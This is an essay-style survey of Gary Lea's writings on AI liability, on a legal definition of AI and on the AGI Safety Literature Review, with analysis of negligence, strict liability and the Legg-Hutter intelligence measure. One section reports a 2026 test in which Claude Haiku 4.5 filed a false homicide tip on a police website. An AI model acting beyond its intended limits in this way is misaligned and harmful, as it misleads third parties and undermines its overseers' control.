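# Gary Lea on AI liability, the legal definition of AI, and the AGI Safety Literature Review

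## Who Gary Lea is and what he wrote about AI

Gary Lea is an intellectual property lawyer who worked in Canberra and, by August 2015, was Visiting Researcher in Artificial Intelligence Regulation at the Australian National University (ANU). He has three known texts on artificial intelligence (AI). Two are short articles for The Conversation, a website where academics write for the general public. In *Who's to blame when artificial intelligence systems go wrong?* (Lea, 2015), he asks who should pay when an AI system causes harm. In *Why we need a legal definition of artificial intelligence*, published the following month, he asks what "AI" should mean in law. The third text, *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), is a survey of research on the dangers of highly capable AI that he wrote with the computer scientists Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter.

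Legislatures have since had to answer both of the 2015 questions, so we can check a lawyer's early guesses against what happened.

### Career

Lea's field is trade marks, the branch of law that protects brand names and logos. According to his profile at Family Law, a British legal publishing site, he holds an honours degree in law, a master's in law and an MPhil, which is a research degree. Between 2010 and 2014 he was a consultant to the Canberra firm Aruna Trade Mark Attorneys and an adjunct associate professor at the University of Canberra. When the undated profile was written, he was a researcher at ANU and an independent trade mark consultant. His AI work seems to have run alongside his trade mark work.

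A Gary Lea also co-wrote a textbook on British trade mark law. It began as Alison Firth's book, after the Trade Marks Act 1994. The second edition is Firth, Lea and Cornford's *Trade marks* (2005), and the same three names are on the 490-page third edition, Firth, Lea and Cornford (2012). This is very probably the same man, since the name and speciality match, though neither the library records nor the profile explicitly links the two.

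The World Economic Forum, which reprinted both of the 2015 articles, is the source for his ANU title. How long he held the post is unclear. *AGI safety literature review* (Everitt, Hutter and Lea, 2018) still gives an ANU email address for him. The university's repository entry for the paper lists all three authors under the College of Engineering and Computer Science and spells his first name "Garry".

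Lea was a trade mark lawyer at an engineering college, which is unusual. The setting probably explains a good deal about the texts, because Hutter was there too. In 2015, when Lea wanted a definition of intelligence that a regulator could use, he chose one that Hutter had devised with Shane Legg, who was by then at Google DeepMind. Lea and Hutter published together three years later.

Lea's earlier line of work also shows in his examples. His first example of why the law needs to define AI is truthful advertising, where the question is when a seller may label a product "AI". To illustrate that one word may need several legal definitions, he uses "goodwill", which trade mark lawyers use to mean a brand's power to attract customers and accountants use to mean the part of a company's purchase price that its other assets do not explain.

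### The three texts

- *Who's to blame when artificial intelligence systems go wrong?* The Conversation, August 2015, about 750 words, by Lea alone. The science news site Phys.org ran it on 17 August. The World Economic Forum ran it as Lea's *Who should we blame when artificial intelligence systems go wrong?* (2015), and the Australian technology site iTnews ran it as an opinion piece, iTnews' *Who's to blame when AI systems go wrong?*
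- *Why we need a legal definition of artificial intelligence.* The Conversation, 2015, about 800 words, by Lea alone. Phys.org's copy of Lea (2015) has the date 3 September. The World Economic Forum's copy of Lea (2015) kept the title, while the American magazine Popular Science changed it, to Lea's *The Struggle To Define What Artificial Intelligence Actually Means*.
- *AGI Safety Literature Review*, 2018, by Everitt, Lea and Hutter. The conference version takes up nine pages, 5441 to 5449, in the proceedings of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, held in Stockholm that July; Everitt and colleagues are in its survey track. A longer version, dated 22 May 2018, has its conclusions on page 20. The part closest to Lea's own field, on public policy, takes up about three of those pages.

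Lea is listed between Everitt and Hutter on the 2018 paper, and the title page has no note of who wrote what. He put his name to everything in the paper but may not have written any given sentence. This uncertainty matters a lot for the mathematics and less for the policy section.

Lea's known body of work on AI is small, with no law-journal articles and no public statements after 2018. The 2015 articles are deliberately slight. He cites no cases or statutes in either, doesn't say which country's law he has in mind, and ends the August article by leaving the problem to his readers ("Over to you"). It would be unfair to judge these articles by the standards of a treatise, but Lea did make some claims that are specific enough to be wrong and worth testing.

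Lea's August 2015 article and the 2018 "AGI Safety Literature Review" share a concern about the danger AI could pose to humanity. Lea opens the article with Skynet, the machine that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films, and concedes that regulation and liability seem tame by comparison. He borrows a reply from the legal philosopher John Danaher, that prompt and thoughtful work on such rules could also reduce the long-term risk to humanity's existence, but he does not explain how.

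One possible mechanism is that a government that already tests and inspects farm robots has the staff, test methods and legal powers to deal with something more dangerous. This works much better for safety rules than for lawsuits, because the threat of a damages claim deters a company only if someone will survive to sue and the company will still exist to pay.

### Regulation and liability

Lea calls regulation and liability "two sides of the same safety/public welfare coin". As he uses the word, regulation aims to make AI systems as safe as possible before anyone gets hurt. After something has gone wrong, liability determines who owes the victim legal redress, usually money.

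A rule that every rung of a ladder must bear a certain load is regulation, and so is a rule that a laboratory must test a sample before the ladder goes on sale. If the laboratory has official authority to do this and formally finds that the ladder meets the standard, its finding is a certification. Suppose a ladder with a badly welded rung is still sold, and a house painter breaks her wrist when the rung gives way. Liability concerns whether the manufacturer, the shop or nobody has to pay for her treatment and lost wages.

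The coin image is right in that each side affects the other. A manufacturer who expects to pay for broken wrists has a reason to check welds even where no rule requires it. A court deciding whether the manufacturer was careless will want to know what the industry's safety standard was. Lea makes this connection when he lists the arguments a manufacturer and a victim would have.

But neither side can simply replace the other, because a safety standard doesn't pay the painter's hospital bill, and damages come only after she has hurt her wrist. Liability also works only if the victim knows what hurt her, can prove it, can afford to sue, and finds a defendant with money. If any of these conditions fails, the manufacturer keeps the savings from its bad welding. They are usually all met with a ladder, but one could easily fail with software from several developers inside a machine made by another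 company.

### Negligence and foreseeability

Lea's discussion of liability concerns tort, the law of civil wrongs (as opposed to crimes), and mostly one tort, negligence. He assumes that his readers roughly know how it works. In outline, the painter has to establish four things:

1. The manufacturer owed her a duty of care. This is easy here, since a manufacturer owes such a duty to the people who will use its goods.
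2. The manufacturer breached the duty, which means that it fell below the standard of care: what a reasonable manufacturer would have done in its place. Skipping a weld inspection that the rest of the industry carries out would be good evidence.
3. The breach caused her injury. If the ladder slipped on wet grass and the rung broke only when it hit the ground, she loses.
4. She suffered damage of a kind that the law compensates, and that was foreseeable.

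A broken wrist or a smashed window is obviously damage, but courts are far more reluctant to compensate for pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not follow from harm to the claimant's own body or property. Suppose the painter was working on a café, and the café owner loses a day's trade because the job is unfinished. The owner will have a hard time recovering that loss in negligence from the manufacturer of the ladder. Much of the harm a malfunctioning machine can do is of this kind, and Lea raises the point in his first example, a driverless tractor that sows the wrong field.

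Lea's argument relies most on foreseeability, which depends on what a reasonable defendant would have foreseen rather than what the actual defendant foresaw. If the manufacturer never thought about its welds but a reasonable manufacturer would have, the accident was still foreseeable and the manufacturer loses.

It is enough for the painter to show that a reasonable manufacturer could have anticipated that people who stand on weak rungs would fall and get hurt. She doesn't have to show that anyone could have predicted her particular fall. The manufacturer escapes liability on this ground only if no reasonable person in its position could have anticipated such harm. That could happen if the weld was sound and the rung failed because of a chemical reaction, not yet discovered by any chemist, between the metal and a common house paint.

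Lea fears that AI will make the undiscovered-reaction case normal. He argues that as AI systems move further from classical programming, more of their behaviour will be "wholly unforeseeable" and not just unforeseen, until an autonomous robot could kill someone and nobody would be liable in negligence. Whether that follows depends heavily on how broadly a court describes the "kind" of harm. Anybody can predict that heavy robot arms sometimes hit people, even if the exact movement of an arm is unpredictable.

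### Liability without fault

One remedy Lea suggests is strict liability, which he explains as liability "without any need to prove fault or negligence". Under a strict rule for defective products, a painter injured by a ladder has to show that the ladder was defective and that the defect injured her. The manufacturer may owe her money even if it inspected every weld carefully.

Under strict liability, the painter must still prove that the ladder was defective and that the defect caused her harm, which may take an expert witness. The manufacturer may also have defences, for instance that she had laid the ladder flat between two roofs and was using it as a bridge. Lea notes that strict liability already existed in 2015 for defective product claims in many places, so he was suggesting that lawmakers extend a familiar rule to AI. This is difficult because it is much less clear what counts as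 a defect in a system designed to work out its own behaviour than in a ladder.

The other remedy he mentions is a no-fault scheme funded by the AI industry. For ladders, this would mean that every manufacturer pays a levy into a fund that compensates injured users. The painter would not need to prove that anyone was careless or work out whether the blame lay with the firm that made the rung, the firm that welded it or the firm whose name is on the ladder. But manufacturers would have less incentive to be careful, because a careless firm would pay no more than a careful one unless the levy rose for firms with bad records. Lea gives the idea a single sentence and does not say who would run the fund or what it would cover.

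### General and narrow AI

The 2015 articles are mostly about machines that do a particular job, such as sowing a field. The 2018 paper is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Everitt and colleagues define as AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence "in a wide variety of cognitive tasks". They contrast it with the systems of the time, which handled only narrow sets of tasks, such as playing Atari video games or driving a car.

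A narrow AI system can still be highly skilled. The program AlphaZero reached the state of the art in several difficult board games but was useless outside board games. A system needs breadth as well as skill to count as AGI.

In the September article Lea draws the same line between general and narrow AI. He thinks researchers moved towards narrow systems partly because they had such trouble defining intelligence in general. He also complains that the older habit of contrasting artificial with human intelligence "merely passed the buck to psychologists". It is a little surprising, then, that three years later his name appears on a definition of AGI that makes a comparison with human intelligence. Everitt or Hutter may well have written that sentence, and it is adequate for a survey, whose readers need only a rough idea of the subject.

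The 2018 definition of AGI would be too loose for a statute. It does not specify how wide a "wide variety" of tasks has to be, or whether a system has to equal the average person or the best specialist in each task. In 2018 this hardly mattered, because every existing system fell far short on any reading. In 2026, a single general-purpose model can do many kinds of intellectual tasks, some very well and others unreliably, so two careful people could apply the definition to the same model and disagree about whether it is AGI.

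## Who is liable when an autonomous machine causes harm

Lea's August 2015 article centers on two hypothetical accidents. In the first, set in the near future, Farmer A sends a driverless tractor to drill seed in his field and it drills Farmer B's field instead. In the second, a decade or two later, a fully autonomous robot injures or kills someone. Lea expects the tractor accident to lead to a complicated lawsuit. The robot accident is the more serious case because he thinks the victim might be unable to sue anyone successfully in negligence.

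### The tractor

Lea assumes that Farmer A gave proper instructions and had no further precautions to take, such as putting radio beacons along the edge of the field. On those facts, Lea is right that A is probably not liable, since A did nothing careless. But this conclusion depends mostly on his assumptions. In a real lawsuit, the manufacturer would try to show that A had drawn the boundary wrongly on the tractor's screen, and A would reply that the screen was confusing.

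Lea thinks the manufacturer is "possibly" liable, and he expects an argument over industry standards and whether the manufacturer's specifications were good enough in light of them. Suppose the standard requires a tractor to know its position to within ten centimetres and to stop for anyone in its path. This tractor met both requirements while working in the wrong field. The manufacturer would argue that it complied with the standard, and B would reply that a reasonable manufacturer would also have made the tractor check that it was inside the job's boundary before lowering the drill, which costs almost nothing. B could win, because courts generally treat compliance with a standard as evidence of care, not proof of it. With a new type of machine there may be no standard, and then the expert witnesses have very little to base their opinions on.

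B also has to show the right kind of damage. If the tractor tore up his young barley, it damaged his property. If the field was bare, B now has a field with good seed in it, and his real loss is the crop he meant to plant and the contract he had for it. Lea leaves open whether that loss is the right kind of damage. The Supreme Court of Western Australia had dealt with a similar case the year before, Marsh v Baxter (2014), in which genetically modified canola blew onto an organic farm and the farmer lost his organic certification for most of the land. The court treated this as purely financial loss, and the farmer lost the case.

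Lea ignores trespass and nuisance "for ease and speed". This makes B's case look a little weaker than it is, because a landowner who sues for trespass doesn't have to prove damage. But B would still have trouble winning if nobody had sent the tractor over the boundary deliberately or carelessly.

Lea then asks what happens if a third party or several developers wrote the software, but doesn't pursue the question. Suppose the manufacturer bought its navigation software from one firm and its field maps from another, and used a third firm's language model to turn A's spoken instructions into a route. B can see only that the tractor was in the wrong place. The manufacturer will blame all three suppliers, and each supplier will blame the other two. To win against the map firm, B must prove that the error was in the map, that the firm was careless, and that it owed a duty to a farmer it had never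 dealt with.

The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that recommends law reform in England and Wales, examines the same problem using the example of a medical diagnosis system. The hospital probably owes its patients a duty of care, but it may have done nothing wrong. The duties of the firms that prepared the data or trained the underlying model are unclear. The Commission also points out that long supply chains are not new. In Donoghue v Stevenson (1932), a case about a snail in a bottle of ginger beer, the maker of the drink was answerable to a consumer it had never met. However, the court in that case did not have to work out which of several companies was responsible for the harm.

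### The robot and foreseeability

Lea argues that if nobody could have foreseen a robot's behaviour, nobody is liable for the harm it causes. But the foreseeability test in negligence applies to the harm, not the behaviour that led to it. In Hughes v Lord Advocate (1963), Post Office workers left an open manhole under a tent, surrounded by paraffin lamps. Two boys went in to explore, a lamp fell down the hole, and the paraffin vapour exploded, badly burning one of them. Nobody could reasonably have foreseen the explosion. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, still found for the boy, because it was foreseeable that a child playing with a paraffin lamp would get burned.

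The Law Commission applies this reasoning to a household robot that injures an infant while cleaning. The makers tested the robot heavily, and it had never hurt anyone. Nobody knows why it did so this time, though it may have mistaken the infant for rubbish. The makers would say that the injury was unforeseeable, but the Commission thinks this would be difficult to sustain because, with AI, "unexpected outcomes are expected". A harm can be foreseeable even if the risk is very small and nobody could have predicted exactly how it would happen. In this case, it is foreseeable that a robot sharing a floor with an infant might injure the infant somehow.

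This is a strong objection to Lea, but courts have not always described the harm so broadly. In Doughty v Turner Manufacturing, decided soon after Hughes, someone knocked a lid into a vat of extremely hot liquid at a factory. A splash was foreseeable, but instead the lid reacted to the heat a minute or two later, and the liquid erupted over a man standing nearby. Nobody had known that this could happen. The English Court of Appeal refused to treat the eruption as a sort of splash, and the man lost his case.

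So some of the gap remains. Suppose a warehouse robot clears a blocked aisle by setting off the fire alarm, and a worker breaks her leg in the rush for the exit. A judge who follows Hughes can say that robots foreseeably injure people in warehouses, while a judge who prefers Doughty can say that nobody foresaw a robot causing a false evacuation. Lea's argument works only for the second judge, and only until the first few accidents of this kind make the harm foreseeable.

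English legal opinion has since moved away from Lea. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, issued a statement on harm caused by AI. The panel concluded that English law can largely cope without a special liability regime, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that the panel also thinks a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input, whereas Lea expected autonomy to make the developer less likely to be liable. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* gives Lea some support, since it summarises the statement as saying that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harms further down the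 chain. The statement is not law, although English judges have adopted earlier ones by the same panel.

Lea's conclusion holds up best, though for a different reason from the one he gives. If the makers of the cleaning robot took every reasonable precaution, they did not breach their duty of care, and the infant's parents lose however foreseeable the injury was. The Law Commission adds that this outcome is not necessarily a flaw in the law. A careful driver who has a sudden heart attack and hits a pedestrian is not liable either.

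That comparison seems a poor fit for a mass-produced machine. A company that sells a million robots, each with a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing someone, should expect about one death a year. It can budget for that, and it keeps the profit from all million robots. The family of the person who dies gets nothing, because the company was careful. This is the ordinary argument for strict liability, and it does not depend on AI being unforeseeable.

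Proof also remains a problem. Even where someone was careless, the victim has to show what a careful developer would have done differently and that this would have prevented the accident. If nobody knows why the robot moved as it did, she may be unable to show either, and the developer has the test records.

### Suing the robot

Lea considers holding the robot itself liable and replies with a friend's joking question about whether AI systems will really be like Isaac Asimov's Bicentennial Man, with a moral conscience and "a hefty bank balance". The point about money is the right objection, because a robot without any can't pay damages.

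An AI system cannot currently be sued in England because, as the Law Commission explains, it has no legal personality, the status that lets a company be sued in its own name. Parliament could grant AI systems this status, but the Commission calls that option "potentially radical" and suspects that current systems are not advanced enough to warrant it. The Commission's reasons in favour included filling gaps in liability, according to Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality*.

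It is hard to see how legal personality would fill these gaps. Suppose the law required every robot to hold $50,000, and one caused an injury that costs $400,000. The victim would be $350,000 short, and the manufacturer could point to the robot as the responsible party. If the law instead required enough insurance to pay in full, the manufacturer or the owner would have to buy it, and either could insure itself without making the robot a legal person. Personality might help if a machine outlived its maker and earned its own money, as Asimov's robot does, but as long as the manufacturer is solvent, it mostly helps the manufacturer.

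Lea reaches much the same place and says that manufacturers and developers will "probably have to be put back into the frame".

### Strict liability

Strict liability of the kind Lea suggests was already partly in force in Australia, where he lived. The Australian Consumer Law, which took effect in 2011, counts computer software as goods. It makes a manufacturer liable to a person injured by goods with a "safety defect", meaning they are less safe than people generally are entitled to expect. So someone hurt by Lea's robot in Canberra might have had a good claim even in 2015. This doesn't contradict Lea, who says only that nobody might be liable *in negligence*, but the gap in liability was smaller than a quick reader of his article would think.

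The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and covers products that go on the market, or into service, after 8 December 2026. It expressly lists software as a product, but excludes free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider how any ability to keep learning after sale affects its safety.

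The Directive addresses two of the problems in the tractor case. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the whole sum from any of them, including the maker of a defective software component, and leave them to divide the cost among themselves. The Directive also makes proof easier. A claimant with a plausible case can get a court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes a defect. The court also presumes a defect after an "obvious malfunction" in ordinary use, which probably covers a cleaning robot injuring a baby. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

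Foreseeability also matters in one of the defences. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge when the product went on the market or while the manufacturer still controlled it. (Australian law has a similar defence.) This is much harder to establish than a lack of foreseeability in negligence, because the manufacturer has the burden of proof, and the test is what could have been discovered rather than what a reasonable firm would have looked for. But nobody has a method for finding every dangerous behaviour of a large neural network before sale, so a robot maker could argue that a particular flaw was undiscoverable. The victim would answer that the defect is the robot's general tendency to misjudge people, which everybody knew about. Hughes and Doughty raise the same disagreement, and the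 courts will have to settle it again here. The European Union lets member states remove the defence for specific categories of product if the public interest justifies it, and household robots seem an obvious candidate.

These rules help the victim of Lea's robot a lot but do almost nothing for Farmer B, who still has to prove negligence. Only natural persons can claim under the Directive, so B has no claim if he runs the farm through a company. Even if he owns the land himself, the Directive excludes damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes, which presumably includes his field. The Australian rules on damage to land similarly cover only land of a kind people ordinarily acquire for private use.

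In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have helped people in B's position bring claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. These measures addressed the difficulty of proof, which is the part of Lea's worry that holds up. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. England and Wales have no equivalent, though a pending Law Commission project on product liability will partly consider AI.

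### An industry claims pool

The main worry about Lea's last remedy, a no-fault pool funded by the AI industry, is that a flat levy gives manufacturers less reason to be careful. Suppose a country has two million household robots, which cause 100 injuries a year at an average cost of $400,000. The pool needs $40 million a year, so a flat levy is $20 a robot. A company that made half of the robots pays half of the levy, even if its robots cause 80 of the injuries.

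| | Robots | Injuries a year | Cost of those injuries | Flat levy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The careless maker | 1 million | 80 | $32 million | $20 million |
| All other makers | 1 million | 20 | $8 million | $20 million |

The careless maker pays $12 million less than the harm it causes, and its competitors cover the difference. This is unfair, but the effect on the maker's decisions is worse. Say a better sensor would cost it $10 million a year and prevent 40 injuries, avoiding $16 million in harm. If the company paid for its own injuries, it would fit the sensor and come out $6 million ahead. Under the flat levy, preventing those injuries would cut the pool's costs to $24 million and the levy to $12 a robot. The company would save only $8 million, because half of the benefit would go to its competitors. That is less than the sensor costs, so the company leaves it out, and 40 preventable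 injuries happen each year.

The usual reply is that the levy can depend on each maker's injury record, as it already does for employers in many workers' compensation schemes. If the careless maker's levy were $32 a robot, fitting the sensor would save it the full $16 million, so it would fit the sensor. This answers the objection well for large companies, but less well for a start-up with 10,000 robots, which would cause one injury every two years at the average rate. A single year without injuries is almost no evidence of whether the start-up is careful. A software update can also change how every robot behaves overnight, so last year's record may not reflect the current risk.

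The European Union allows something like Lea's pool. Member states may set up schemes, preferably without public money, to compensate victims who get nothing because no company can be held liable or because the liable company is insolvent or no longer exists. A pool that supplements strict liability in this way weakens incentives less, since a solvent company still pays for its own defects. It would also cover victims whose claims fail because of the undiscoverable-defect defence. This seems a better use of Lea's idea than making the pool an alternative to strict liability, as he presents it.

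### The Philadelphia police tip

On 18 July 2026, the AI company Anthropic was running a test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carried them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude filled in the form to say it might have information about a case. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records and was never passed on to the police.

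Blame is easier to assign here than in the tractor example because Anthropic developed the model, wrote the instructions and ran the test. It therefore fills the roles of Farmer A, the manufacturer and the software developer. But nobody can simply assume that its instructions were proper. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), quoting the company's own report, says that they banned logging in, purchases and "anything destructive" but "did not rule out form submissions". Anthropic also took 72 days to find the tip, which it discovered in its logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). A claimant could cite both the instructions and the delay as evidence of breach.

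The company could not avoid liability by arguing that the harm was unforeseeable, either. A company that lets a model carry out tasks on random live web pages and doesn't forbid it to submit forms can expect it to send somebody a form it shouldn't, even if nobody could have predicted a false murder tip to this particular police force. Lea thought this sort of behaviour would escape the law of negligence, but it probably would not escape on grounds of foreseeability.

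The claim fails for lack of damage, because nobody was hurt and no detective followed up the tip. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as "minimal". If detectives had spent a week on the tip, the city's loss would have been wages, which is pure economic loss, and the city would also have had to persuade a court that Anthropic owed it a duty of care. A man wrongly arrested because of the tip would have a much more serious complaint, although Anthropic would argue that the police had made their own decision to arrest him.

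Criminal law doesn't obviously help. Making a false report to the police is typically a crime only if the person knows the report is false. The Law Commission says that for such offences in English law, a *person* must have had the required knowledge. No one at Anthropic knew about the tip when the model sent it.

None of Lea's three remedies changes the result. Strict liability and a claims pool both compensate for damage, and there was none. Suing Claude would be pointless for the same reason, whether or not it had any assets. Yet the same test on a different page could have done real harm, and the police told technology companies to take "all appropriate steps" to prevent false submissions. Although Anthropic had no prospect of having to pay damages, it switched off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

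## A legal definition of artificial intelligence

In his September 2015 article for The Conversation, Lea claims that laws and policies on AI "simply will not operate" without a usable definition. A levy on the AI industry would need one, because someone has to decide which companies belong to that industry, but Farmer B can sue over his field without proving that the tractor was intelligent. Lea then proposes a definition, with many reservations.

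### Lea's argument

Lea defines "artificial" and "intelligence" separately. By "artificial" he means not occurring in nature, or not occurring there in the same form. He includes the second condition so that the law would still apply to machines built from modified biological material. That precaution proved sensible in 2022, when the Melbourne company Cortical Labs reported that brain cells grown on a chip had learned to play the video game Pong. But a statute would need an exception for animals, because the wording also seems to cover those, such as border collies, that centuries of breeding have left with no wild counterpart.

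"Intelligence" is harder to define because philosophers connect it with consciousness, thought, free will and mind, and Lea expects no help from them soon. In 2014 the Russian technology billionaire Dmitry Volkov gathered leading philosophers on a yacht to discuss these subjects. They reached no consensus, and one of them, David Chalmers, thought none was likely within a century. Lea avoids this problem by focusing on what a regulator needs to know, which is what AI scientists and engineers make and any danger it poses to the public. Lea therefore concludes that the law should start from what most of those scientists and engineers mean by "intelligence".

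That conclusion doesn't follow, because Lea's premise is nearly as good a reason to ignore engineers' definitions as it is to ignore philosophers'. If a regulator's interest is danger, the obvious thing to define is the danger. A regulator who worries about crane accidents, for example, needs to know how much a crane can lift and what happens when a cable snaps, but can do the job without learning what engineers mean by "strong".

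Lea chose Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition, which the 2018 paper also uses. It says that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ...". An agent is anything that observes and acts, and an environment is whatever it acts in, such as a chess game or a field. Lea likes the definition because it makes no comparison with humans and because a regulator could specify environments and measure ability in them.

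Lea's definition has another advantage, which Lea doesn't mention, in that it doesn't narrow as machines improve. Weitzel points out in *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that definitions requiring "complex" goals cover less and less, because people stop calling a task complex once a machine can do it. Chess seemed to be the core of human intellect in 1958, but after a computer beat the world champion in 1997, experts called the winner a "quick moron". Under Lea's definition, chess remains one environment among many, however routine it becomes.

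### The formula behind the definition

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turn their sentence into a formula, which gives each agent a single score:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- Υ(π), pronounced "upsilon of pi", is the intelligence of the agent π.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. The simulation may include chance events, such as coin tosses.
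- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ. It lies between 0 and 1 and represents success at the goal.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen computer. Legg and Hutter call this computer the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

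The weights are necessary because infinitely many environments can't all count equally in a finite total. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the evidence is the best bet. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A polynomial fits the same four numbers and continues with 58, but an intelligent person doesn't bet on it. An agent that makes the simpler bet will tend to do well under these weights.

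The formula gives sensible results for narrow systems. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue has a very high V in chess, but its total is very low because chess has a small weight and Deep Blue is useless in almost every other environment.

Two of Lea's reservations concern AIXI, the theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score under the definition. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its observations, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Lea objects that a real computer can only approximate this, and that AIXI has no model of itself, though he notes that a recent variant called reflective AIXI might fix the second problem. Neither objection weakens the definition much, because it can be used to score real agents even if no perfect agent exists.

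The exam has a similar flaw. No program can calculate K for every environment, because there is no general way to be sure that a shorter description doesn't exist. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) accordingly says that building a practical test from the measure is "not straightforward". An approximation would be fine for research but awkward in a statute. Suppose a robot scores just below a legal threshold, and then a mathematician finds a shorter program for one of the environments the robot is good at. That environment now weighs more, so the robot's score rises and it becomes an AI system in law, even though the robot itself hasn't changed.

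### The choice of reference machine

The score also depends on the reference machine, which is a bigger problem. Suppose the law applies to any system that scores at least 0.4, and there are only two environments, an empty field and an orchard full of fruit pickers. System A is excellent in the field and poor in the orchard. System B is mediocre in the field and fairly good in the orchard.

On one reference machine, the field has a complexity of 1 bit and the orchard 3 bits, so their weights are 1/2 and 1/8. System A scores 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1/8 = 0.475. On another machine, the complexities are reversed.

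| | Success in the field | Success in the orchard | Score if the field is simpler | Score if the orchard is simpler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.475 | 0.2125 |
| System B | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3375 | 0.4125 |

Of the two systems, the law applies only to A with the first machine and only to B with the second, although neither system has changed.

This can happen because a reference machine is rather like a programming language. A field takes very little code to describe in a language with a built-in command for straight lines, but the orchard may be easier to describe in a language with a built-in command for the way people move around.

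Legg and Hutter say that K is "nearly independent" of the machine. Any such machine can imitate any other with the help of a translation program, so switching machines adds at most the length of that program to K. But the formula uses K as an exponent. In the example, each complexity changes by two bits, which multiplies or divides the weights by four. A translation program of 100 bits, which is less than 13 bytes, could change a weight by a factor of about 10^30.

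Hutter himself helped prove how much the choice of reference machine can change an agent's score, in a paper dated about six weeks after Lea's article. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes an environment in which one first action brings the maximum reward forever and another brings nothing forever. With a suitable reference machine, this environment gets 99.9% of the total weight, so every agent scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending only on its first move. Whatever first move AIXI makes, there is another reference machine that makes that move the one that brings no reward. AIXI, the most intelligent agent possible on one machine, therefore scores almost zero on another. By a related argument, there is a machine on which an agent that does nothing comes as close as you like to the top score.

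Leike and Hutter regard such machines as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory test of which machines are natural. A parliament could name one in the statute, as it fixes units of measurement, and the score would then have a definite meaning. But every company would lobby for the machine that put its own product below the threshold, and the parliament would have no correct answer to defend.

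Even with an agreed machine, favouring simple environments is a strange policy for a safety regulator. A hospital ward takes far more code to describe than noughts and crosses, so it would count for far less in the total, although mistakes there can kill people. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) objects to the same feature on other grounds. It welcomes the "wide range of environments" but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

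Lea adopted the verbal definition but not the formula, so a regulator who follows him could pick a list of realistic environments and test systems in each. This is much more workable, but Lea still has a reservation that certification has to divide intelligence into sub-abilities such as movement and communication, which may not fit a definition based on general intelligence.

I think this is his best point, and it does more harm to his proposal than he admits.

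Suppose a tractor steers perfectly but often fails to notice people. The inspector needs to know about that failure, and an overall score would hide it. Once the regulator has a good set of separate tests for tractors, it no longer needs the word "intelligence".

### Defining the risk instead

In *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019), the German legal scholar Schuett argues that lawmakers shouldn't use the term "AI" to decide what a regulation covers. A law journal published the final version in 2023. Schuett cites Lea as wanting a "single" legal definition, which is a little unfair, since Lea says the law may eventually need more than one.

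Schuett sets six requirements for a legal definition, drawn from European and American legal principles and from good legislative practice:

1. It must not include things that don't need regulating.
2. It must not leave out things that do.
3. It must be precise enough to settle whether a given case falls under it.
4. People without expert knowledge should be able to understand it.
5. Officials and courts should be able to apply it with little effort, using information they normally have.
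6. It should survive technical change.

He finds that existing definitions of AI fail the first three and clearly pass only the last, and that it is debatable whether they pass the other two. The definition Lea chose does about the same. It is easy to read and has aged well, but it has no cut-off, and "wide range" could mean ten environments or ten million.

Its worst failure is on the second requirement. Schuett notes that a definition based on achieving goals can exclude a driverless car that doesn't reliably recognise pedestrians, because the car is bad at its job. Lea's tractor, which drilled the wrong field, has the same problem. The more often it makes that mistake, the less intelligent it counts as and the weaker the case for applying the law to it, when for safety purposes more mistakes should make the case stronger.

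Schuett proposes that lawmakers start from the risk and define its main sources: how developers build a system, what people use it for, and what it can do. His example is a rule for police facial recognition systems built with supervised learning, a method in which a program learns from labelled examples. Such a rule is precise, but each added condition gives suppliers another way to avoid it. A supplier could switch to a different training method and sell the police a system with the same faults. Schuett concedes that none of the three elements covers everything it should on its own.

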